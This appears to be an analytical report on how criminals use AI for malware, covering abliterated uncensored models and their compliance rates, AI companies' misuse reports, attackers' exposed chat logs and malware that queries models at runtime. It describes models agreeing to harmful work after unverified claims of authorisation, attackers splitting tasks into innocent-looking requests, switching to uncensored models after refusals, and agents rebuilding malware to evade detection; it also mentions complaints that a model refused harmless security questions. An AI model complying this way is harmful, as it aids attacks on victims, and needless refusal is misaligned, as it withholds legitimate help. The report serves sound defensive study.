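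About half the repositories in Sokhansanj's survey derive from Meta's Llama models. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came second, and its share rose from 16.6% to 32.1% over the period. Similarly, 10a Labs found that Chinese models rose from 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have stayed close to half since. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's popularity as an open-weight family. The most common size in Sokhansanj's survey was about eight billion parameters, which suits a good home graphics card but is far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

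According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025, when a free program let users remove a model's refusals with a single command. The rate then rose to about 338 a month. Part of the increase reflects curiosity about the program, since nearly half the people who used it published only one model. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

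### How often altered models comply

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* checked its classifications by asking each model 55 harmful questions, five on each of 11 subjects. The paper counted an answer as a response if the answer contained none of 227 common refusal phrases. Uncensored models responded to 69% of the questions and censored ones to 23%. The gap was wider for malware questions, at 89% against 30%. Two other language models rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and both gave the uncensored models' malware answers an average above 4.5.

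The researchers then compared altered models with the models they came from, which is a better test of what the alteration did.

| How the model was made | Questions the source models answered | Questions the resulting models answered |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 21% | 78% |
| Abliteration | 13% | 68% |
| Merging | 62% | 66% |
| Compression | 72% | 68% |

Merging and compression changed little because the source models were already mostly uncensored. Fine-tuning and abliteration removed most refusals, though the altered models still failed to answer between a fifth and a third of the questions.

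Sokhansanj got similar results from a smaller test of 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The requests covered election disinformation, criminal instructions and ways around regulations, among other subjects. The altered models complied with 74.1% of the requests on average and the unaltered ones with 18.8%. One of the five unaltered models, a small one that DeepSeek had trained on its larger model's output, complied with 41%, so some models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. Neither a model's size nor its compression made a clear difference to how often it complied.

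This comparison is less exact because the originals of most of the altered models were not among the five. Sokhansanj also chose large and recent models from each family, so the average may not hold for all 8,608 repositories. A language model scored this test too, and vague answers counted as compliance.

Counter-terrorism specialists reported similar results in July 2026 from a pilot test on terrorism rather than malware. They graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and gave each request a harmful purpose, a neutral one or a claim to be doing research. They recorded whether the model refused, complied, or gave a warning and then complied, and whether the answer went beyond what a web search would provide. Two of the models had had their refusals removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals.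 Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, so even a model with its training intact may help someone who lies about their purpose.

All these tests measure how often models comply with requests, not how well they write malware. The graders read the answers but did not run any code, so the size of the refusal gap is a poor guide to how much altered models help a malware author.

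### What people build with them

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* looked for criminal use on AI websites, the code-sharing platform GitHub and underground forums. It found 52 websites and 229 GitHub projects that used uncensored models. The abstract describes "hundreds of malicious applications", but the researchers classed only 43 of the websites and 14 of the GitHub projects as offering malicious services. Most of these 57 were for sexual role-play. Ten websites and no GitHub projects offered help with hacking or malicious code.

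The forum evidence is more directly relevant to crime. The researchers searched Hack Forums, XSS and BreachForums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty promoted applications, including WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a free, private alternative to the criminal chatbots on sale, and one shared a script for doing so. These users clearly thought downloading a model was better value than subscribing to a service. But 32 listings is a small number, and none shows that anyone used these models or applications in an attack.

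More recent evidence is suggestive but similarly thin. The AI security company Alice told NPR that when a user on a cybercrime forum wanted help getting a model to make scam calls, another user advised them to try a program for removing refusals.

10a Labs found 1,643 GitHub applications built on uncensored models, far more than the earlier study. It classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious, compared with 6% in the earlier study. The number of applications grew quickly between the two studies, but much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. 10a Labs' malicious category covers hacking, fraud, malware and any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing software each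 made up 16%.

Readers can rarely tell from a GitHub page whether a hacking tool is meant for criminals or for penetration testers. Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards can help with security research and with catching wrongdoers. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counter-terrorism centre, said that police might use one to simulate possible attacks. Some people object in principle to a few large companies deciding which topics are allowed in everyone's software. Others want to use these models to write fiction that mainstream models won't write.

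### What downloads and repository counts miss

Download counts are an unreliable guide to which of these models matter because they don't measure the number of users. Sokhansanj explains that Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person. Someone who starts a fresh cloud computer every day may download the same model each time, which can make one user look like hundreds. A company can also download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

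The 8,608 repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. One ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million, so the whole collection was downloaded about as often as a single widely used model. Compressed versions made up nearly half the repositories but only a tenth of the downloads, which suggests that many of them have few users. 10a Labs considers compressed versions more important than their download figures suggest, because developers choose models that are easy to install. It found mentions of a separate model library that installs models with one command in 43% of applications, and mentions of downloading from Hugging Face in 14%. Both views could be right, since Hugging Face's figures do not cover downloads from other sites.

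Download counts also don't show why people downloaded a model. Academics, security companies and journalists have to download uncensored models to test them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reported that five "uncensored" models, downloaded 2,428 times by late November 2026, contained traps meant to infect users' computers with malware.

Private use, by contrast, leads the surveys to understate criminal use. A criminal group needs only one copy of one model, and can use it for months without leaving any further trace on a public site. It could also remove a model's refusals itself and never upload the result. The surveys can therefore show that altered models are plentiful and easy to get, but a change in their number doesn't show whether crime has risen or criminals have stopped using them.

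### Selling access to a stripped model

The largest open-weight models used to be harder to access than smaller ones, because few people have the hardware to run them. Around the beginning of September 2026, the Palo Alto startup that sells stripped models began offering one based on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released the month before. Customers could use it through a web browser or an API, so they didn't need their own hardware. Z.ai had delayed publishing the weights because of the model's hacking abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

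According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, a spokesperson for the startup said that its models would still not produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. The startup's website claimed that the original model's reasoning and coding ability "carry over unchanged", but Sokhansanj found somewhat more errors and failed answers among altered models, probably because the alteration had made them less stable.

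The startup Abliteration.ai argues that defenders have to reproduce an attack before they can stop it. It advertised its model for offensive security work and for testing AI agents, jobs that other models refuse. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* quotes a co-founder who wants to let defenders "move as fast as possible". Many customers had complained in June that Anthropic's new Fable 5 model turned down harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. Some security companies saw value in using models with refusals removed for advanced testing, while others preferred to fine-tune existing models.

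Critics worried about who else would sign up. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared such models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to do harm. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, forecast a "grey market" in what are effectively jailbroken copies of mainstream models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, found it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

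The defensive argument would be stronger if the startup could tell defenders from attackers. It offered a moderation layer but let customers set their own limits, and a customer planning a crime has no reason to set any. The startup said it was working on ways to prevent violence, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks, so a criminal could open an account about as easily as a penetration tester.

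## AI companies' own reports of malware written with their models

The makers of closed models can see what their users ask for, which gives them evidence that outside investigators lack. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all publish reports on misuse that they have found and stopped. These leave little doubt that mainstream models with safeguards have helped people write malware, some of which attackers used on real victims. The reports are weaker evidence of how common this is, because each company sees only its own users and chooses which cases to publish.

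### A ransomware seller with little coding skill

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a UK-based seller who built ransomware with Claude, the company's model, and had advertised it on criminal dark-web forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware cost $400, a kit that added a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller claimed the products were only for education and research.

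The ransomware could encrypt files across a network, delete the backup copies that Windows keeps and avoid some security software. Anthropic concluded that the seller apparently could not have written the encryption or fixed the program when it broke without Claude's help. This is better evidence of uplift than Unit 42's tests of WormGPT 4, because the person using the model was a criminal with little skill, not a security researcher. But Anthropic gave no sales figures and identified no victims, so it is unclear whether anyone used the ransomware successfully.

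Anthropic also caught a more skilled developer, a Russian speaker who understood the inner workings of Windows but relied heavily on Claude to write the code. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code, with uploads from Russia, the UK and Ukraine. Anthropic took this as a sign that the developer might already be using the malware on victims. Malware authors also upload their own files to test which antivirus products catch them, but uploads from three countries make it less likely that testing explains all of them.

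### Extortion of at least 17 organisations

Another criminal in the same report used Claude for much more than writing malware. This person used Claude Code, a version for programmers that can run commands and edit files itself, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. In about a month, the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

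Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal move through victims' networks and sorted the stolen files. It also analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

Claude also helped with malware by disguising an existing program so that Windows' built-in antivirus software would not recognise it. When the first attempts failed, Claude suggested others. The criminal had told Claude that the work was authorised security testing, which is hard for a model to check.

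In this campaign, a mainstream model helped with the hard parts of an attack, which researchers had mostly skipped when demonstrating criminal chatbots. Claude was working as an agent, which mattered because it could detect a failure and try again.

Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could now have the impact of a criminal team. That may be right, but the person in this case was probably not a beginner, because they gave Claude a detailed set of preferred methods to follow. Anthropic also did not report how many victims paid.

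### Rebuilding malware after detection

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. An espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 ran one of them. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the group's activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

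GTG-20006 had malware for Windows computers and phones, and used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its tools. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until nothing detected it. The group then placed the new version on disposable servers for use against victims. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

Security companies have traditionally slowed attackers by adding rules that recognise their malware, which forces them to spend time rewriting it. Anthropic argues that a capable group can now get past new rules faster than defenders can write them. It qualifies this with "at least in theory", and gives no figures for how long a rebuild took or how often the new version worked on a victim's computer. The argument applies mainly to rules that recognise a file's code. Rewriting malware may be less effective against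 products that watch what a program does as it runs.

Anthropic found that the group had planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods, reaching targets through hotel Wi-Fi, in July 2026, so not all the evidence comes from Anthropic.

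The other cases involve very different attackers. Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, used Claude to develop malware and to search for unknown flaws in security products. A French-speaking hacktivist broke into at least 14 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, during a month of using Claude with stolen API keys. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days to try to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to reach the model failed.

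Some capable attackers evidently think a better model is worth stealing access to, even though safeguard-stripped models are free. These cases do not show that most attackers agree, because Anthropic would not see those who have no interest in Claude. Anthropic also warns that it picked the most notable and novel cases, which are not typical misuse.

All the cyber cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no cyber misuse of Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and pointed to the extra safeguards that limit their use for harmful hacking. The only misuse of these models in the report was a case of illicit distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. This is encouraging, but the two models also had less opportunity for misuse, because Fable was still new in June 2026 and Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos. Any misuse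 that Anthropic failed to detect would also be missing from the report.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases cannot show what attackers usually want from a model. To investigate this, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The study leaves out accounts banned in the same period if there was too little detail about the malicious activity to classify it.

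The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue divides attacks into 14 tactics, broad aims such as getting into a network or stealing data, and lists many techniques for achieving each. The accounts used Claude for all 14 tactics. The study recorded 13,873 actions, and the median account used 16 techniques.

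| What the accounts used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers in a victim's network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of these accounts therefore used Claude to prepare for attacks, and few used it to make decisions inside an already breached network. This pattern shifted slightly during the year. Capability development, the category that includes writing malware, fell by 12% between the first six months and the second, while searching a victim's network for user accounts rose by 8.9%.

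#### What the 67.3% measures

The 560 accounts in the table's first figure are a share of the 832 that Anthropic noticed, banned and could describe in detail. The figure doesn't measure the share of all malware that people write with Claude. If 10,000 people wrote malware with AI that year, Anthropic could have banned the same 832 accounts and found the same 560 developing malware whether 9,000 of those people used Claude or only 600 did.

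It may not describe Anthropic's other banned accounts either. Someone who works on a piece of malware for weeks leaves a longer record, which is easier to classify, than someone who gives up after one suspicious request. This probably makes malware development look more common than it is among all banned accounts, though the size of the effect is unknown.

The category also includes some tools that would not ordinarily count as malware. Guru and colleagues mention custom scripts, automated management of online accounts and ways to stop websites from recognising a browser, as well as code for hiding inside other programs. They do not report how many of the 560 accounts obtained working software.

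#### How Anthropic scored risk

Anthropic scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up ratings for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Under such a formula, a person who had built working malware but had no known victim would have scored zero, and Anthropic wants to catch such people before they find a victim. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

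The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic attributes this partly to users, including those with little or moderate skill, asking for more help with live attacks. Accounts that used Claude to move through a victim's network scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

Better detection may also explain some of the rise, as the study acknowledges. Anthropic's classifiers, which automatically flag harmful requests, helped to identify the accounts and fed into their scores, so improvements to the classifiers could have changed both which accounts were included and how they scored. Claude also became more capable during the year, so someone making the same request in both halves might have received more useful help in the second. The rise is real among these accounts, but it is unclear how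 much of it reflects a change in what attackers do.

Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of an account's score, with a correlation of only 0.28. The number of techniques used was no better. The highest-scoring account belonged to an espionage group that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025, and it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group stood out because its software let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human involvement. Four-fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code, so access to an agent did not by itself make an account high-risk.

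### State groups and Gemini

In November 2025, Google reported that government-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China were using Gemini at every stage of their operations. A February 2026 report from Google Threat Intelligence Group gives examples of such groups using it to develop tools. APT42, which works for the Iranian government, used Gemini to write and debug code for new malware and to research ways of exploiting software flaws. Hackers probably from APT41, a Chinese group, used it to fix errors, translate code and explain how to use open-source tools.

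Some of this work supports attacks without being malware. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT27, another group linked to China, had used Gemini to develop a program faster for managing a fleet of internet-connected devices. The group probably wanted to pass its traffic through the devices to hide where its attacks came from. A company with a fleet of delivery vans might need similar software, which makes such requests hard for a model to recognise as malicious.

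Gemini's safeguards sometimes worked. UNC795, a group based in China, used Gemini several days a week to fix code, do research and develop tools for breaking into computers. Its requests triggered Google's safety systems, and Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create capabilities that Google prohibits. Google also disabled the group's accounts and other assets. Gemini probably did help with more ordinary tasks, since the group kept returning to it.

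SecurityBrief New Zealand, reporting on Google's November 2025 findings, described a China-linked group that got around Gemini's safeguards by giving its requests an innocent explanation. The group received information it could use to attack a computer system, and later used the same explanation when working on phishing and on malicious code for websites. Google then acted against the group and strengthened Gemini's refusals.

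### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI published several malware cases in 2025. One of them, *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025), describes a Russian-speaking developer who used ChatGPT to refine Windows malware, debug code in several programming languages and set up the servers that would control infected computers. The developer knew Windows well and hid the malware in a tool for video-game players.

In October, OpenAI reported the Russian-speaking operator who asked for innocent-looking components, as well as Korean-language accounts that had sought help with malware and the servers to control it. The Korean-language accounts' activity resembled a campaign that Trellix had linked to phishing attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions. OpenAI (2025) also banned accounts that had used ChatGPT for phishing and scripting. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, and someone had reportedly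 sent phishing messages from an email address used to register one of the accounts.

Malware was much less prominent in OpenAI's 2026 reports. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, has eight case studies, which cover scams, covert propaganda and the targeting of individuals, but not malware writing. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) again dealt with propaganda. People had surely not stopped asking ChatGPT for malware. OpenAI chooses which cases to write up, so the decline in published malware cases might have nothing to do with what criminals were doing.

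### Disagreements about uplift

The three companies seem to disagree about how much their models help attackers. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* concluded that attackers were using AI "to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability from our models". In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported productivity gains but had not seen state groups make any breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. By contrast, Anthropic wrote in September that sophisticated attacks no longer required sophisticated attackers.

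Part of the disagreement is about what counts as uplift. Anthropic assesses how much AI adds to an attack's speed, scale and depth, whereas OpenAI's statement is about new kinds of attack. Anthropic agrees on that narrower point, since the operations in its September report relied on familiar methods such as phishing and stolen passwords, and none depended on an entirely novel technique. Anthropic claims that AI now does much of the work that used to require a skilled team, which makes attacks cheaper and lower-value victims worth attacking.

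A capability that already exists can still be new to the person who acquires it. Criminals had used ransomware for decades before the UK seller made some with Claude, so the case added nothing novel in OpenAI's sense. But if Anthropic is right about the seller's skills, the seller would have had nothing to sell without Claude. The same help might save a state group with its own programmers only a few days.

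The dates also matter because models improved greatly between October 2025 and September 2026, and Google's assessment changed. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reported in September that criminals and state groups were increasingly using AI to automate and scale up attacks. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that such activity had crossed "a significant threshold", as attackers moved from simple prompts to systems of several AI agents working together.

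None of the three companies has shown how much its own model helped attackers compared with older tools, another company's model or a safeguard-stripped one. The case reports can't settle this. Anthropic can see what the ransomware seller made with Claude, but not what the seller would have made without it. If a free stripped model would have worked almost as well, Claude in particular gave the seller very little uplift, even if AI in general gave a lot.

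### Incentives and blind spots

A company that reports misuse admits that its safeguards failed, which is a reason to publish little. But publishing also shows that the company monitors for misuse, and a frightening case suggests that its model is powerful. Anthropic's cases support its broader argument that AI is becoming more dangerous and needs careful developers. Google sells security products, and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced the November findings alongside a service that uses Gemini to defend against such attacks. These interests could affect which cases a company selects and how it describes them, though they don't make the reports false.

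The number of published cases also depends on how hard a company looks for them. After finding the ransomware seller, Anthropic introduced new ways to detect people uploading, modifying or generating malware, so it would probably have found more cases even if misuse had stayed the same. Some discoveries seem to have involved luck. A Chinese group used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government systems, and Anthropic found the campaign through ad hoc searching rather than an established system for detecting that kind of activity.

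Anthropic has published more detail about malware than OpenAI has, but this is poor evidence that criminals prefer Claude to ChatGPT. Anthropic may investigate more or be more willing to publish what it finds. If companies were ranked by their published cases, those that never investigate or don't publish their findings would look safest. For example, an outside researcher, rather than xAI, revealed that one version of WormGPT ran on xAI's Grok.

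Even a company that searches carefully for misuse sees only part of an operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a group linked to China using software that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts and so spreads the group's requests across three companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Each company might then see a few harmless-looking requests and miss the purpose that connects them.

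In May 2026, Google found a program that criminals planned to use to attack many organisations through a previously unknown software flaw. The style of the code convinced Google that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, but Google did not think the model was Gemini. Another company may have had records of the criminals' conversations with the model and not recognised their importance, or the criminals may have run a model on their own computer, in which case no company had such records.

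Sharing information reduces some of these gaps. In the June edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI welcomed Google's and Anthropic's reports because its own view was incomplete. Anthropic's September 2026 report also included technical details that security teams can use to search their own systems for the same attackers. Martin noted that OpenAI's similar reports lacked such details, but that Anthropic had not published broader figures on how much misuse it was detecting.

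Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a dozen published cases come from a few dozen detected operations or from thousands. A count of the penetration testers and other honest users whom the companies banned by mistake would also help, since the reports include only accounts the companies judged malicious.

Once a company closes an account, it can also no longer see what the owner does next. In October 2024, North Korean hackers who target software developers with fake job offers created four Claude accounts, using internet addresses and domains that Google and another security company had already linked to them. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of the accounts immediately, and the hackers abandoned the others without entering a prompt. The hackers still developed new malware, and their campaign compromised more than 140 victims. Anthropic could not tell from its records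 whether they had used another model or none.

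## Evidence from malware samples and attackers' logs

Security researchers outside the AI companies can sometimes fill these gaps by recovering attackers' conversations with AI, taking malware apart, and studying the traces an attack leaves on a victim's network. A recovered conversation usually shows which product the attacker used, but finished malware rarely does unless it has to contact a model to work.

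### Logs that attackers exposed

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex save records of users' requests on the computers they run on. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of such records from attackers' machines. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had accidentally exposed the records online and had mostly used closed models. Some appeared to be using stolen company accounts.

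The logs have an advantage over the AI companies' own reports because they cover several companies' products, and none of those companies chose the cases. The logs can also show what an attacker did after a model refused.

Talos found that safeguards gave little protection on any of the platforms. Attackers rarely needed an elaborate jailbreak. Usually they told the model they were allowed to do the work, and it complied without proof. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the models were "in a tough spot" because they also have to help people who research vulnerabilities for a living.

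Some individual cases make the safeguards look a little better than this. One person with little programming knowledge used a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send it. The model started to object once the purpose became obvious, but it had already written the basic tool. The person still needed its help to fix faults, and had to argue for each repair. In other logs, models refused to attack a live website without written permission, then helped with a different attack after a short assurance.

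The study can't show how often a refusal ends an attack, because someone who gives up after one refusal leaves little for researchers to find. Talos also describes its collection as "significant" without giving its size.

Results depended heavily on the attacker's existing skills. Beginners made tools that technically worked but could not improve them. A French-speaking operator did better, using AI to turn public research on a software flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and access keys. The system's target list had 9,180 servers, and its output included data from 54. Talos judged this person better at running break-ins than at programming, so AI seems to have made up for the weaker skill, but some features of the finished tools did not work as described.

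(The risk scores in Anthropic's study of banned accounts, which skill predicted poorly, did not measure how well the attackers' tools worked.)

AI logs on an attacker's server do not prove that AI wrote the malware there. In one case, a Turkish-speaking operator broke into other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 mining at once. The operator constantly used AI to run servers and repair code, but Talos found no conversation that directly connected AI to the mining tools.

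### A switch to an uncensored model

The Talos study includes rare direct evidence of an attacker changing models because of a refusal. A Spanish-speaking attacker had set up an AI agent to look for weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram, some of which handle cryptocurrency. The first model refused, and the attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the agent copied a database with details of more than 1,300 users and prepared a cryptocurrency withdrawal.

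The refusal therefore delayed the attacker but did not prevent the attack. Talos did not name the uncensored model, so it is unclear whether the attacker ran it privately or rented access from a host that could have intervened. This is only one case, and most of the attackers Talos describes had little reason to switch models because the ones they already used complied with their requests.

Attackers probably run models locally more often than the logs indicate. Talos studied records left by cloud-based assistants, so it was bound to find mostly cloud-based models. Software for running a model locally may keep no such records, or may keep them in a form that nobody is looking for. Talos also relied on logs that attackers had mistakenly left on open servers, and more careful attackers may also avoid sending criminal requests to an American company. The study is good evidence that attackers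 use mainstream assistants and often get what they want from them, but it can't show what share of attackers prefer them to stripped models.

### Malware that contacts a model while running

Most malware written with AI does not use a model once it is finished, but a few programs send requests to a model while they run and act on the answers. These programs are easier to trace because they must contain the model's address and usually its name. Google Threat Intelligence Group described several in November 2025, and its 2026 reports added more.

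| Malware | Model it used | What the model supplied | Stage it had reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model | Commands for collecting documents and system details | Russian state hackers used it against Ukraine |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | New versions of the malware's own code | Experimental |
| QUIETVAULT | Whatever AI tools the victim had installed | Searches for passwords and other secrets | Attackers used it in real operations |
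| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Code for the next stage of an infection | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini | Directions for operating an Android phone's screen | Unclear |

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google had seen contacting a language model during a real operation. APT28, a group that works for the Russian government, disguised it as an image generator. While the victim used the program, the malware got commands from the language model Qwen, ran them without checking them and sent the results to the attackers.

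APT28's use of Qwen shows that state hackers have used an open-weight model in a real attack, but it is weak evidence of demand for models stripped of their safeguards. The model name is that of Alibaba's standard release, which has its safeguards intact. APT28 also gave up privacy, the main advantage of an open-weight model, by reaching Qwen through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen access tokens. A hosting company can revoke a stolen token as easily as Google can close a Gemini account.

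The QUIETVAULT malware steals software developers' access tokens, then uses AI tools already on the infected computer to look for more, so whoever wrote it did not have to choose a model. If those tools rely on a closed model, the model's maker receives requests that appear to come from a legitimate customer.

Researchers can disagree about the purpose of AI in malware even when they know which model it uses. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the security company ESET, which discovered PROMPTSPY, thought the malware used AI for only one feature. PROMPTSPY sent Gemini a request fixed in advance to find out where to tap so that the phone would keep the malware open. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that the developers had designed the AI component for a wider range of tasks, because the malware supplied the goal separately from the rest of the request. This is evidence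 of what the developers planned, but does not show that they used PROMPTSPY for those other tasks.

The maker of a closed model may be able to disable malware that depends on it. Google shut down the accounts and other assets it had linked to PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. PROMPTSPY's developers seem to have expected this, since they could send infected phones a new Gemini key without reinstalling the malware. An attacker who ran a model on their own server would avoid this risk, and the malware might reveal nothing about the model except the server's address. Samples therefore under-represent private models for much the same reason that logs do.

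### Why ordinary models write parts of malware

The malware HONESTCUE prompted Gemini to write a short program that downloads a file and runs it. Many legitimate programs do this to install updates. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that the prompt was not malicious in itself and was unlikely to look malicious to anyone who didn't know about the malware. Gemini had no information showing what the file would contain or that the program would run on a stranger's computer.

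PROMPTSTEAL's requests were similarly ordinary. A company technician might want a list of a computer's hardware and running programs, or copies of employees' documents before replacing their computers. The requests were criminal because the computer's owner had not agreed to them and the malware sent the results to Russian hackers.

An attacker who can divide a malicious program into innocent parts can get those parts from a model whose refusals work as its maker intended, then combine them. Removing the refusals would not help much with these parts, because the model would not have refused them anyway. The phrase "malicious model" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that malware comes from a model that is willing to do harm.

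Talos found attackers who had divided a whole operation among more than a dozen AI agents, each with a narrow job, so that no single agent's task looked like an attack. The agents broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that any model had refused.

An attacker who divides the work must know which parts the malware needs and how to fit them together. A mainstream model will still refuse a beginner who can only ask for finished ransomware, so a stripped model may be most useful to the least skilled. The maker of a closed model may also notice the pattern across many requests, as OpenAI did with the Russian-speaking operator who asked for components. At least one program in the table, PROMPTFLUX, did not rely on innocent requests. It sent Gemini open requests for help with avoiding antivirus software, and Google used what it learned from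 the case to strengthen Gemini's refusals.

### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025, ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered "the first AI-powered ransomware", PromptLock, in samples on VirusTotal. The program contained written instructions for a language model, which produced new attack code each time the program ran. ESET called it a proof of concept but warned that the threat was "very real".

Two days later, ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Md Raz, a doctoral student, told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*). ESET had known only one thing about its origin, that the uploader was in the United States.

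ESET correctly described how the program worked and identified the model it used, which SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* gives as gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b. But ESET could not tell from the code who had written it or why, and a file on VirusTotal may never have infected anyone. Some coverage overstated ESET's mistake. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* wrote that ESET had assessed the files as functional ransomware from malicious actors, but ESET's announcement had already called PromptLock a proof of concept.

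One clue that PromptLock was not a working criminal product was the Bitcoin address in its instructions, which reportedly belonged to Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, so a criminal would not have received any ransom paid to it. Such clues can mislead, because real attacks may also use unusable payment addresses. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described JADEPUFFER, an attack on a real company system in which an AI agent encrypted a database. Trend Micro notes that the agent used a placeholder payment address and failed to save the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying.

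*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), the university team's paper on its prototype, divides a ransomware attack into four phases: examining the computer, finding sensitive files, attacking them and writing a ransom note. A small program sent the model one task at a time, checked whether the resulting code worked and, if not, requested a correction. The team used no jailbreak. Each request looked legitimate on its own, and the program never gave the model the whole plan. The model mostly complied, but it refused a few times when tasks involved stealing or destroying data.

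Raz and colleagues chose open-weight models partly because they expected commercial providers to block the requests and suspend their accounts. They therefore thought account monitoring would be a bigger obstacle than the model's refusals, but did not test this with a commercial provider. The experiment also left out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The researchers assumed the attacker already had access to the computer, and did not try to evade security products or spread to other machines.

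### Judging authorship from code style

When malware does not contact a model, analysts have to judge from the code whether AI wrote it. In early 2026, IBM X-Force researchers found a program, which they named Slopoly, on a server during a ransomware attack. Their report, *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks*, lists the signs that a language model had probably written it: long explanatory comments, careful error handling, thorough logging and clearly named variables. Criminals who write their own code seldom bother with all of these. The comments also falsely claimed that the program could change its own form.

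The Slopoly malware gave a criminal group access to a server for more than a week, although IBM called the code "mediocre at best". A member of the IBM team told IT Brew (2026) that this mediocrity was "likely temporary".

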